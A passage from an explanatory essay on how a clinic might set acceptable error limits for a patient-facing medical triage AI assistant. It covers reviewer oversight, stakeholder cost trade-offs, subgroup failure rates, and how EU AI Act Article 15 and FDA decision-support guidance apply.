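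According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, this tendency seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A clinic therefore can't take $h$ from the literature. It could measure $h$ by giving its nurses simulated messages with wrong answers from the assistant and counting how many they correct. The test should include answers with convincing citations.

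Some checks shouldn't lower the requirement at all. If the nurse sees only the messages that the assistant passes on, she never sees the message from a patient whose heart attack it has classed as indigestion. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary can't notice a symptom that the summary leaves out. Vague wording that misled the assistant may also mislead a reviewer who reads the original message. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which are probably harder to catch than dangerous recommendations because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

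A thorough check can also take as long as writing the reply without the assistant. At two minutes per answer, a nurse can review 240 answers in an eight-hour day. If she could have written that many replies herself in that time, the review costs 0.5 per message, the same as doing without the assistant.

### Whose costs count

So far the clinic has chosen the exchange rate, but other people might choose very different ones. The figures below are invented.

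| Who decides | Needless visits as bad as one missed emergency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer that pays for visits and late treatment | 24 | 4% |
| Patient who would lose a day's pay | 49 | 2% |
| Clinic | 99 | 1% |
| Patient with young children | 499 | 0.2% |
| Developer who could be sued over a missed emergency | 9,999 | 0.01% |

The developer doesn't pay for needless visits, so if it set the threshold alone, the assistant might send nearly everyone to urgent care. If the insurer set it alone, a patient with a 3% chance of an emergency would stay at home, because the insurer doesn't suffer the harm when an emergency is missed.

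Some of these positions deserve more weight than others. Compensation paid after a lawsuit mostly shifts the loss from the patient to the developer, so adding it to the patient's injury would count much of the same harm twice. Crowding in urgent care is an additional harm because it affects other patients, and someone who thinks only of their own risk will leave it out. Clinicians' time matters for the same reason.

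People can disagree about the exchange rate and still agree on some decisions. In the earlier table, the assistant that misses 0.2% of emergencies beats sending everyone to urgent care at every exchange rate from 9 to 999, so people with any of those rates should prefer the assistant, though they would still disagree about its threshold. Vickers and colleagues expect thresholds to vary with patients' preferences, and an assistant could ask patients how worried they are about missing something serious. But a frightened patient might answer differently an hour later, and the requirement must include a strictest acceptable limit that doesn't depend on the answer.

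An average failure rate can also hide a group that suffers most of the harm. Suppose 10% of emergency messages come from people writing in a second language. If the assistant fails on 1 in 50 of their messages and never fails on anyone else's, it still meets the limit of 1 in 500 overall. The clinic should apply the limit to each large group separately, which would take about 1,500 emergency messages per group. Xian and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between the groups for which the assistant performs best and worst. That helps find the problem, but a developer could close the gap by making the assistant worse for everyone else, so the clinic needs the limit as well.

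Costs can also differ between groups, as they did for the patients who lived alone or on an island. A single decision curve assumes that every patient has the same costs and benefits, so the clinic should draw separate curves for groups where these differ greatly.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and may use backup plans to achieve robustness. The article sets no numerical limits and doesn't distinguish between severe and minor errors. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck,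 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The severity of errors matters more in deciding which systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI in a regulated product can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. Once a system is classified as high-risk, though, the wording of Article 15 is the same whether an error wastes time or kills a patient.

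Lawmakers have postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and, as CMS notes, to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for a triage assistant would depend on how the law classified it. Before the change became law, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) noted that systems already on the market before the rules apply may not have to comply unless someone significantly modifies them.

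Technical standards could eventually supply more detail, because the law presumes that systems that meet them comply with it. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, a standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January 2026, clarifies which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition for falling outside it, quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that this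 review may not be enough, because physicians who reviewed the citations and thought they supported a wrong answer usually accepted the answer.

The exemption would probably not cover the triage assistant, because patients would use it directly. The FDA continues to apply its device policies to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence.

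Neither Article 15 nor Xian and colleagues' specifications sets a stricter robustness limit for errors that do more harm, and the FDA guidance is about which software counts as a device. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* comes closer because it gives criteria for adjusting robustness and human oversight in proportion to the risk. Until regulators or standards bodies adopt specific limits, a clinic that buys an assistant can write its own limits into the contract, along with the test the developer has to pass.
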